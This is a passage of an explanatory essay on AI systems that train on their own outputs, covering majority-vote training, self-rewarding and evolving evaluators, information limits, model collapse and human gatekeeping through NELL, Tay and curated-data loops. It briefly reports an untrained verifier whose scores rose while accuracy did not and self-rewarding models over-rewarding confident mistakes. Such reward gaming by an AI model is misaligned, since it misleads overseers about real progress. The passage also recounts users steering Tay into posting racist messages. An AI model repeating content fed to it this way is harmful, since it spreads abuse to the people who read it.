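Real training can do better than this. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on majority votes raised the accuracy of a model's majority answers from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent on a standard maths test. If training on each problem affected only the answers to that problem, wrong majorities would have stayed wrong.

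Wilson and colleagues attribute this to all problems sharing the model's parameters. In the batches they studied, less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answer to a problem came from that problem's own contribution to the update, and the rest came from other problems. Wrong labels largely cancel out if they push the parameters in unrelated directions, while right labels push in a common direction. Once a batch contains more than a few dozen problems, quadrupling its size roughly halves the effect of the errors relative to the useful signal.

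In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 problems, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely for 82 per cent of them.

Wilson and colleagues also deliberately corrupted true labels. If 30 per cent of the verdicts are reversed at random, they offset an equal number of the 70 per cent that remain correct, so the update keeps its direction but has 40 per cent of its original strength. The experiments agreed with this calculation. But when the researchers reversed the same share of verdicts by a rule, choosing those on the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

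They also found that a learned reward model gave a worse training direction than majority vote, because it favoured the same kind of answer on every problem. This contradicts the usual ranking of reward models above majority vote. An evaluator that makes more errors can be better for training if its errors are unrelated to one another.

The finding applies to individual updates, and training with the true answers still produced better majority answers in the end. The finding also fits the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed. Once a model starts giving the same final answer to different problems, its errors become related and reinforce one another.

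Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies, all of which helped to avoid or delay the collapse. The first was to stop training when accuracy fell on a small set of problems with known answers; 1 per cent of DAPO was enough. The second was to take all the votes from the original model before training began, so that the model couldn't raise its reward by changing the labels. The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. The first remedy brings in an outside signal, although the known answers are used only to decide when to stop training, not to reward the model.

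More recent methods add other safeguards. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes one that monitors whether right answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes over, and another that also compares answers to related questions. But the survey notes that such rewards still depend on the model's own answers, so they can't guarantee correctness.

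### Evaluators that change during training

The 2013 LessWrong commenter wanted a self-training system to have a good evaluator and also to judge whether proposed new ways of evaluating itself were any good. Several systems now change their evaluators during training, and one can check what each uses to distinguish better evaluators from worse ones.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a language model write several answers to each instruction and score them itself, then trained it to prefer the high-scoring ones. The same weights wrote and scored the answers, so training changed how the model scored as well as how it wrote. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, from later that year, added a step in which the model also compared its own judgments and was trained to prefer the better ones.

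Comparing verdicts comes closer to what the commenter wanted, but it doesn't provide an independent check. If the model has learned the wrong date for a battle, it will tend to write that date, accept it when judging the answer, and approve that judgment when comparing verdicts. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that self-rewarding methods tied to a model's confidence over-reward these confident mistakes. The researchers supplied the instructions for scoring answers and comparing verdicts and kept them fixed, but such instructions can't correct a wrong date the model has learned.

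A different approach is to train the judge with information that it won't have later. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observe that a model can often find the error in a solution if it also sees a correct one. They have one copy of the model see the correct solution and act as a teacher, while a second copy learns to give the same feedback without seeing it. They also reward the second copy for correctly accepting or rejecting solutions.

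The trained verifier then helps a model revise its answers. Wu and Raghunathan tested this on maths problems that Qwen3-8B solved sometimes, but less than 20 per cent of the time. After 20 rounds of feedback and revision, the model solved 27.4 per cent with the trained verifier and 20.6 per cent with an untrained one. The untrained verifier's scores kept rising while accuracy stayed the same. On a set of hard science questions, the trained verifier raised accuracy from 1.5 to 21 per cent.

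Wu and Raghunathan next used the verifier's feedback to train the model that writes the solutions. They began with a version that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. On the same kind of maths problem, its first-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent, even with no verifier in the test. The known answer still determined the reward, so the verifier's mistakes could lead to bad feedback but couldn't make a wrong answer count as right.

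In another version, the model gave itself feedback and never saw a correct solution. Across both groups of maths problems, its first attempts were right 29.8 per cent of the time, up from 23.7 per cent before this training, compared with 31.2 per cent with the trained verifier. After 20 rounds of revision, the gap was wider, with 39.4 per cent right using self-feedback and 43.3 per cent using the verifier. The model could therefore do without a trained verifier, with some loss of accuracy, but its reward still came from known answers.

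### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob and colleagues go further by letting a system write new evaluators and replace old ones. The Red Queen Gödel Machine takes its name partly from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. The other part comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The system edits the code around a language model and leaves the model's weights alone:

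1. A language model edits copies of existing programs, including both the agents that do tasks and the evaluators that grade them.
2. For a period called an epoch, one evaluator stays fixed and grades all the agents that need it.
3. Meanwhile, the system tests new evaluators on a fixed set of examples that have human or objective labels.
4. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator takes over if it has a higher score on those examples than the old one.
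5. The system deletes every result that depended on the old evaluator, because the new one may have graded differently.

To allow for luck, step 4 scores each evaluator cautiously, using the 5th percentile of the range of accuracies plausible given its results so far. An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples scores about 0.53, while one right on 70 of 100 scores about 0.62, so the second would win despite its lower success rate.

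On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the system's best agent passed 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, compared with 75 per cent for a similar search without evolving evaluators. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The search also scored the coding agents with the benchmark's own tests, so the evolving code reviewer supplemented those tests.

There were no such tests for writing scientific papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the papers from the system's best writer, compared with 21.8 per cent for the fixed-evaluator search. No human reviewed the papers, and one of the four reviewers came from the system. On mathematical proofs, including the system's own grader changed which method scored higher. With that grader on the panel, the system's best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a method designed by people. Without it, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08.

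Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct the reviewers' leniency towards AI-written papers. Whenever a new reviewer took over, they collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and judged 80 per cent of the labelled papers correctly. But the researchers had decided that reviewers should be stricter, and nobody had established that each of the collected papers deserved rejection.

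### Does the forum's criterion separate real systems?

These systems change different parts of the evaluation, but each has something that it can't change.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | The model that writes and scores answers | The scoring instructions |
| Meta-Rewarding | The same model, which also compares its verdicts | The instructions for scoring and comparing |
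| Self-Trained Verification | The verifier | Correct solutions and known answers |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The code of the agents and evaluators | The labelled examples and the rule for replacing evaluators |

The Red Queen Gödel Machine meets the commenter's criterion on a literal reading, because it tests proposed evaluators and keeps the better ones. It also writes the evaluators, which the commenter left open as a possible further requirement. Meta-Rewarding judges individual verdicts, not new methods of reaching them. Self-Trained Verification produces a better verifier, but the researchers chose the method, and the system doesn't compare that method with alternatives.

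A stricter reading would also require the system to choose the standard for judging evaluators, which none of the four does. A system that did would need a further standard to make that choice, or it could not tell whether a change was an improvement. Chen and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a system keeps improving by a standard that is no longer worth pursuing. They argue that detecting this takes a point of view outside the system's own criteria.

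Few systems meet even the literal version of the criterion, since loops without human review are rare even among the 318 papers that Chen and colleagues classify as work on improving evaluators. AlphaGo Zero fails it because the rules of Go never change. STaR and Absolute Zero also fail, although all three systems train on outputs they generated themselves. Yang and colleagues use a broader definition that allows outside verifiers and does not impose this requirement.

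The criterion also includes systems that don't train on their own outputs. Suppose an email provider has three methods for judging whether a "not spam" report is genuine. The provider could treat the methods as experts in Hedge and adjust their weights as its staff check a sample of reports. If an engineer proposed a fourth method, the program could test that too. The program would then be judging new ways of evaluating the filter's feedback, which meets the criterion, but it would still be an ordinary online learner.

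## What a system can gain from its own outputs

A model that both writes and judges its own training examples has no outside signal of what is right. Some such models have still improved a great deal, at least for a while, though it isn't obvious how they could learn anything this way. Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly doubled its accuracy at its peak when its only reward came from the majority vote among its own answers.

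### Why a closed loop can't add information

The case against self-training rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose a model has to name the winner of a cup final between two evenly matched teams. A newspaper that is always right provides 1 bit of information about the result. The model's memory, if it is right about such matches 80 per cent of the time, provides about 0.28 bits.

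The model then writes an account of the match, and a new model learns the result from this account alone. If the first model writes the opposite of what it remembers 5 per cent of the time, the new model will be right 77 per cent of the time and have about 0.22 bits of information about the result. If the first model always wrote what it remembered, the new model would get the full 0.28 bits. Rewriting the account could not add more, because the account depends on the match only through the first model's memory.

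Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to self-training. If X stands for the truth about a task and Zₜ for the model after t rounds of training on its own outputs, then

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

where I is mutual information. Random sampling gives the model a variety of candidates, but it can't indicate which of them are right. If an outside signal S also affects the training, the limit rises:

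I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The last term is the information in the signal that the model doesn't already have. In the cup final example, the newspaper would add the missing 0.72 bits, while a second model with exactly the same memories would add nothing.

Li, Sun and Deng had a judge infer from a conversation what the user wanted and decide whether replies provided it, then repeatedly retrained the judge on its own verdicts. The judge accepted fewer replies after every round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the replies hadn't changed.

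They conclude that synthetic data improves a model only when an outside signal shapes the loop. The inequality doesn't prove this, because it limits what the model's parameters reveal about the task, not how often its answers are right. For example, if a model's most common answer is right but many of its attempts are wrong, training on the answer chosen by majority vote can raise its accuracy without any new information. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) derives the same inequality for models that train themselves, and acknowledges that the inequality doesn't determine how a loop uses its information or when that information runs out.

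Some designs that seem completely closed still take in outside information. A spam filter that trains on its own labels, for example, also takes in unlabelled mail, from which it can learn which words occur together.

### What computation can add

Mutual information also doesn't measure the work needed to reach a conclusion. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so by this measure a note listing the factors adds no information for a reader who already has the number. If the number had hundreds of digits, finding the factors without the note could take more computing time than anyone has.

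*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero's weights take up megabytes and encode openings, tactics and strategies that nobody could read off from the rules of chess. Classical information theory seems to imply that it learned little or nothing, because what it learned came from running a short program containing the rules and the training method.

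Epiplexity is a proposed measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough way to estimate it is to add up how far a model's loss is above its final value throughout training. The total is small if the model learns everything right away or never learns anything.

Finzi and colleagues tested this on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A fixed rule updates every cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

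| Rule | What happened in training | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicted the row perfectly | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | Low |
| 54 | The model kept improving as it trained for longer | High |

Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left-hand neighbour, so 48 updates just shift the row. Rule 30 produces rows that look random to any observer without enough computing power to follow every step. Rule 54 produces patterns that are complicated but partly predictable. All three programs are about equally short and need the same amount of computing to run, so computation can create something worth learning but doesn't always. Epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for any particular task.

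A system can therefore work out some skills for itself, but someone or something has to observe facts. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly distinguishes computation, which makes the implications of existing data easier to extract, from observation, intervention and independent checking, which can add new information. For example, a model that knows the rules of algebra can get better at solving equations without new rules, but a program that forecasts electricity demand can't deduce tomorrow's meter reading, however long it trains on its own forecasts.

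This fits Song and colleagues' finding that filtering its own answers helped a large model a lot with sudoku and hardly at all with trivia. Many tasks fall in between. A coding assistant can work out a sorting algorithm, but it has to look up or test how another company's software responds to a request.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how a model can improve without outside feedback. They argue that the model contains "hidden knowledge" that is hard to get out, and that self-training makes this knowledge easier to reach. They call this sharpening, which they define as shifting a model towards the responses it scores most highly.

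The score they study most is the probability that the original model gives to a whole response. A language model can easily calculate this for any response, but finding the most probable response can be extremely hard, because the model writes one piece at a time and the number of possible responses is enormous.

Suppose a model starts a maths solution by factorising 60 per cent of the time and by expanding the brackets 40 per cent of the time. After factorising, it finishes in one of three equally likely ways, so each complete solution has a probability of 20 per cent. After expanding, it finishes in the same way nine times out of ten, so that solution has a probability of 36 per cent. A program that always takes the most likely next step will factorise and produce one of the 20 per cent solutions, even though the 36 per cent solution is more likely overall.

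Sampling gets around this. If the model writes eight solutions, there is a 97 per cent chance that they include the one it has a 36 per cent chance of writing on each attempt, and the model can pick it out by comparing probabilities. If the model then trains on the solutions it picked, it can learn to write them at the first attempt, so it needs eight attempts only during training.

Huang, Block and colleagues tested this kind of selection on seven models and six tasks, with 50 samples per question. It often gave better answers than taking the most likely next step. For a subset of these models and tasks, they also trained the models on the chosen answers, and the trained models kept much of the benefit.

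Sharpening only helps if the responses that a model scores highly are also good. If the 36 per cent solution in the example contains a mistake, training will make the mistake almost certain. The model also has to produce a good response often enough for sampling to find it, a condition the researchers call coverage. They prove that methods that filter samples need coverage, although reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely responses can in theory work with less. The process also slows as the gap between generating and verifying closes, so in Sun and colleagues' equations, a model that starts with a larger gap ends up better.

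### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

An answer key or a set of software tests brings in outside information, so the inequality allows a model trained with one to learn something new. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Most of them measure this with pass@k, which Song and colleagues used to measure variety. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

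pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and averaging over the problems gives the overall score. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is a rough guide to what the model can solve at all. Training can raise one and lower the other, as in this invented example:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving each of 50 easier problems | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of solving each of 50 harder problems | 2% | 0.1% |
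| Pass@1 | 26% | 40% |
| Pass@256 | 99.7% | 61% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models did better than their base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) when given one attempt at maths, programming and image-based problems, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On Minerva, a maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters beat its trained version by about 9 per cent when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

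A model that makes hundreds of attempts could reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base model's lead. The trained model's lack of variety doesn't fully explain it either, because making its outputs more random didn't close the gap.

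Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k tested. This is what one would expect if those solutions contained methods that the base model lacked.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but doesn't give it new ones. But what a model can "already reach" depends on how many attempts it gets, and they acknowledge that with an astronomical number, even a program that picked words at random would solve everything. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is also of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. People may not need an answer key to find the right one, however. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a majority vote over the attempts often matches the best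 results of reinforcement learning.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the answer depends on the task. On AIME, a maths competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model overtook its trained version when both had many attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. On Zebra puzzles, logic puzzles that use clues to establish facts such as who lives in which house, the trained models solved more than the base model even with many attempts. The paper suggests that the base model's original training probably included fewer such puzzles than maths problems, which would have left more for reinforcement learning to add.

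Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, trained a small model for longer and on a wider mix of tasks. Its researchers reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it made.

### The evidence from 2026

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives some support to both sides. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. But it had solved them in 23.5 per cent of single attempts, so they were moderately difficult, and the test could hardly have revealed a new ability.

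The same paper found that short training mostly taught the model to format its answers correctly. When the researchers continued for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent on a measure that is lenient about formatting. This suggests that a short run can miss a real gain in reasoning, although the original model might still have found the same answers by sampling.

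Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with about a billion parameters through 13 stages of training on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9. They interpret this as sharpening, because the model could solve nearly all the problems from the start. But its coverage grew, whereas we would expect it to shrink on Yue and colleagues' account. A rise of 2.4 points near the top of the scale is weak evidence for either view.

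Studies of what happens inside the models also disagree. Bangera and Gupta planted mistakes in solutions and could detect them from the model's internal activity about equally well at every stage of training, so training hadn't given the model a clearer internal sign of an error. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that appear only after reinforcement learning and presents them as new reasoning abilities. However, the ones it describes respond to phrases such as "we can write" or to the template for a final answer, so they may be new habits of presentation rather than new ways of reasoning.

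A more promising explanation is that reinforcement learning can combine skills the model already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple sub-tasks lets a model build long chains of reasoning that it couldn't produce before. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right half of the time. It will solve a 5-step problem about 3 per cent of the time, which is often enough for training to reward correct attempts. But it will solve a 20-step problem only about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is 0.02 per cent. If training on the short problems makes each step 95 per cent reliable, the model will solve the 20-step problem 36 per cent of the time.

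By Yue and colleagues' measure this is a new ability, even though the model could already do every step. The calculation assumes that a model that can do the steps will also combine them, but *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that this isn't guaranteed. In its experiments on artificial tasks, reinforcement learning improved a model only if the model already solved the complete task occasionally; mastering the separate steps was not enough. After training on examples of how to combine the steps, the model began to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

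What a system can gain from its own outputs depends on the model and the task. Reinforcement learning can make a model reliably solve a problem it already solves sometimes, and practice on shorter problems may help it solve longer ones. But if the model never solves a problem and no easier problems lead up to it, there are no correct answers to reward, even with an answer key.

### Model collapse

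Checking outputs against an answer key at least filters out wrong ones. Repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered outputs can make it steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse.

The simplest case is a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose the heights in a population have a standard deviation of 10 cm (a variance of 100 cm²). A program fits a bell curve to the real heights, draws 100 made-up heights from it, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process with each new curve.

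The maximum-likelihood fit, which makes the sampled heights as probable as possible, uses their average as the new mean and their average squared distance from it as the new variance. The heights lie a little closer to their own average than to the mean of the curve they came from, so this underestimates the variance:

expected new variance = old variance × (n − 1)/n

With n = 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent in each generation. It is 99 after one generation, about 90 after ten and about 37 after a hundred. In a typical run, the variance after a hundred generations is only about 13, because a few runs with high variance pull up the average. The mean also wanders, usually by several centimetres, because nothing ties it to the real population any more.

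*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses a version that corrects the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays constant, but the actual variance in every run still eventually shrinks towards zero. The changes multiply, so a fall of 10 per cent followed by a rise of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original variance.

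Words can disappear in a similar way. Suppose a word occurs three times in a long text. If a model that reproduces the word frequencies writes a new text of the same length, the word has a 95 per cent chance of appearing. If it doesn't, a model that learns only from the new text will give it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in 2024 by showing that models trained repeatedly on generated data lose the rare parts of the original data first.

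The process can be slow. Suresh and colleagues show that the number of generations it takes a model to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. A bell curve takes about as many generations to collapse as there are samples in each generation. With 10,000 heights per generation instead of 100, the maximum-likelihood variance falls by only about 1 per cent in a hundred generations.

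### Keeping the original data

In all these examples, new data replace the old in each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if the data accumulate instead. They trained small language models on children's stories, had each model write a new set as large as the original, and trained a fresh model on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. With only the new stories, each generation was worse at predicting stories from the original collection. When they kept all the stories, the later models did as well as the first or slightly better.

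They also analysed a simple linear model in which each generation's error adds to the errors before it. The table shows roughly how the total grows, with the first model's error set to 1.

| Data for each new model | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest outputs, in a fixed amount | 10 | 100 |
| Only the latest outputs, in a steadily growing amount | 2.9 | 5.2 |
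| The original data and all outputs so far | At most 1.55 | At most 1.63 |

In the last case, generation i adds at most 1/i² to the total, so the total never exceeds about 1.64. In the middle case, it adds 1/i, and the total grows without limit, though very slowly. Even synthetic data alone can keep the error bounded if the amount grows fast enough. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows this for estimates of a mean when the number of samples doubles in each generation, but the tenth generation then needs about 500 times as much data as the first.

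GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the main experiment, so the original data could be useful without coming from people. However, they did have to come from outside the loop and stay in the training set.

Accumulating data worked less well with images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that a face-generating model's error still rose, though much more slowly than when they replaced the data, and its faces gradually lost details such as glasses. They also cite an earlier experiment on a much smaller dataset, in which a different kind of image model deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated.

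Later work is more pessimistic, partly because it defines collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays below a fixed limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A model whose error had levelled off at 1.6 times the original could therefore count as collapsed under the second definition but not the first. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small share of synthetic data can start a collapse, and that the share of real data must stay high enough to keep training stable. If synthetic stories accumulate for a hundred generations, the original ones make up only about 1 per cent of the total.

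Averages can also hide who is affected. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that less common languages and marginalised communities may suffer earlier and more severely, because they often appear in the rare parts of the data, which disappear first.

Companies don't have to use every model they train. *Context Collapse* (2026) calls its analysis of repeated fitting a kind of worst case, because people are unlikely to adopt a new model that does worse than the old one. Selection by people adds outside information, as an answer key does. But neither the original data nor a reliable answer key guarantees that a model's outputs will stay varied. Yue and colleagues trained a model on a fixed set of maths problems with correct answers, and it still lost the ability to solve some of them.

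## What human gatekeeping limits

People chose every problem and every correct answer in that experiment, but the model still lost those solutions, which nobody had wanted. Choosing the training material gave people only partial control over what the model learned. The LessWrong commenter of 2013 described this kind of control in saying that a system still has a gatekeeper if its user decides which data it can consider.

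People can refuse something at four points in a learning loop. An email provider, for example, can keep some messages out of its spam filter's training data. It can have staff pick which of the filter's outputs to train on, or write a formula that scores them. Finally, it can decline to install the retrained filter.

### Choosing the inputs

Whoever picks the data limits which facts a system can learn. If a company removes every document about a merger from its training data, the model can't work out the merger's date by practising.

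Keeping a skill out of a model is harder, because the model may build it from skills it already has. Suppose engineers remove every worked solution to simultaneous equations but leave in the lessons on ordinary algebra. A model that can rearrange one equation and substitute it into another may already solve a few of the missing problems by chance. If something checks the model's answers, training can then teach it to solve such problems reliably. AlphaZero likewise learned its openings and tactics starting from only the rules.

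Some facts get through even when the person who picks the data removes them. If a company deletes one employee's salary from a table but leaves the other nine salaries and the total, the missing salary can be recovered by subtraction. The person who picks the data can therefore exclude only what the system can't work out from the rest, given its computing power and the feedback it gets.

### NELL

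NELL (Never-Ending Language Learner), a program meant to read the web continuously, shows how much can get past people who control the inputs. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010, and *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge et al., 2010) describes its first 67 days.

NELL started with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team, with 10 to 15 examples of each. It had a collection of 500 million web pages and could also search the live web. From its examples, it learned phrases that suggest a category, such as "mayor of X" for cities. It used the phrases to find new members of the category, added the best-supported ones to its store of beliefs, and used the larger store to learn more phrases. NELL was therefore self-training in the older sense.

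The choice of categories and relations limited NELL, since this version couldn't add new ones. But it could reach conclusions without finding them stated on a web page. For example, it learned that an athlete plays in the same league as the athlete's team. It used rules like this to conclude that Dan Fouts, an American football player, was in the NFL.

NELL also accumulated mistakes. Carlson and colleagues had people judge 100 beliefs from each third of the run, so the percentages below could be off by up to about 10 points.

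| Rounds | Beliefs added | Correct | Implied number of false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

Over the whole run, NELL added 242,453 beliefs, of which about 74 per cent were correct. Accuracy fell during the run, partly because NELL found the easy facts first and partly because its mistakes led it to learn further mistakes.

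People did very little to correct NELL. They reviewed only the general rules it proposed, for a few minutes after every ten rounds, and approved 92 per cent of them. One rule they rejected would have led NELL to treat blogs in the media business as New York newspapers. But only 1,914 beliefs, less than 1 per cent of the total, rested on the rules alone, and most of the others came from phrases that nobody checked.

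Better inputs would have prevented some of the errors. Of the phrases NELL classified as card games, 40 per cent were correct in the first third of the run, 20 per cent in the second and 0 per cent in the last. One of the wrong ones was "deposit casino bonuses free online list". Carlson and colleagues attribute the errors to the amount of casino spam on the web.

The team behind Watson, IBM's quiz program, avoided this problem by picking its sources for their quality. Sterrett contrasts Watson with NELL in *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence*. In a random sample of 3,500 *Jeopardy!* questions, the IBM team found that more than 95 per cent of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. A narrow choice of sources therefore limited Watson little on the quiz, though it might have limited a program with NELL's broader task much more.

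NELL's developers later let visitors to its website vote on whether its beliefs were correct. Sterrett suggests that accepting votes from anybody may explain some of NELL's stranger beliefs. In January 2014, NELL assigned 99.2 per cent confidence to the belief that Ross Perot, who had lost two presidential elections, held the office of president.

### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known example of what can happen when anyone can supply the inputs. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on Wednesday 23 March 2016, and Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called it an experiment in "real-time machine learning". It soon began posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline and apologised on the Friday. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, who blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset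 of people" in the first 24 hours and admitted to a "critical oversight".

Before releasing Tay, Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering, studied how different groups of users got on with the chatbot, and tested it under a variety of conditions, according to Lee's statement, which Neowin quotes. Microsoft's earlier chatbot, XiaoIce, had about 40 million users in China (Microsoft, *Learning from Tay’s introduction*, 2016). But Tay lacked a gate that worked against people who were trying to make it misbehave, and the experience with friendlier users hadn't revealed the gap.

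It is less clear what Tay learned. PCWorld reported that Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that when users told Tay to "repeat after me", it both repeated the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. If so, the attackers were choosing Tay's training data, but if Tay only repeated the phrase, the feature was badly designed and we can learn little from the episode about learning from users.

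Reviewing each message by hand would not have been practical. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* says that Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended it, which is more than one tweet a second even over a full 24 hours.

### Choosing among the outputs

People can also let a system produce outputs without restriction and then decide which ones it learns from. Midjourney, an image generator, answers each request with four pictures, and the user can ask for a larger version of one. A dataset called JourneyDB collects the pictures that users enlarged. A new image generator trained on this dataset learns from outputs that people have selected.

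Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if this process repeats. They give every output x a reward r(x), which measures how much users like it. It is simpler to work with eʳ, which we can call the output's appeal. Each round has three steps:

1. The model produces K outputs.
2. A user picks one of them. The chance of picking each output is its appeal divided by the total appeal of all K.
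3. After many such choices, a new model trains on the picked outputs alone.

They prove that

new average appeal ≥ old average appeal + (K − 1)/K × (variance of appeal) / (highest appeal)

The average appeal therefore rises whenever outputs differ in appeal, and it rises faster when they differ more. It eventually reaches the highest appeal of any output, and the variance falls to zero.

The proof assumes that users have the same preferences in every round, that appeal has an upper limit, and that the original model has some chance of producing outputs close to that limit. It also assumes that each new model reproduces the selected outputs in exactly the right proportions, which a real model can only approximate.

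Suppose a model produces two styles of picture, A and B, equally often. A has an appeal of 3 and B has an appeal of 1, so a user who sees one of each picks A three times out of four. With two pictures per request, the shares change like this:

| Round | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 74% | 26% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The average appeal starts at 2 with a variance of 1, so the formula gives a lower bound of 2.17 for the average after one round. The actual average is 2.25.

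B almost disappears even though users still choose it in a quarter of direct comparisons. The result is the same whether every user picks B occasionally or a quarter of them always prefer it and end up with a model that hardly ever produces it. Variety survives only among outputs that tie for the highest appeal, and these keep their original proportions to each other.

The "highest appeal" is the highest that the original model could produce. Users who choose among four pictures can't choose one that the model would never draw. In this theory, selection removes abilities and habits from a model without adding any. A real neural network can do a little better, because training on some pictures also changes how it draws others.

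Showing users more pictures at once speeds up the process. When the number is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by its appeal and rescales, as Hedge does. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of this have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t. A company that uses such a penalty can hold it constant to keep the model fairly close to where it started. In the curation loop, the equivalent penalty weakens with every round, and after a hundred rounds it is a hundredth as strong as after the first.

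Adding real data in every round prevents the collapse. If half of each training set in the example came from a fixed collection with equal numbers of A and B, A's share would level off at about 62 per cent. Whoever chose that collection would have a lasting influence on the model, alongside the users who pick the pictures.

Selection also passes on the selectors' biases. In experiments with small images, Ferbach and colleagues replaced human choices with a classifier's confidence and found that retraining could introduce biases that grew over the rounds. Selectors may also want different things from the model's users. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) show that the model is sure to improve for its users only if the two groups' preferences are positively correlated, even when real data is added.

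### When selection backfires

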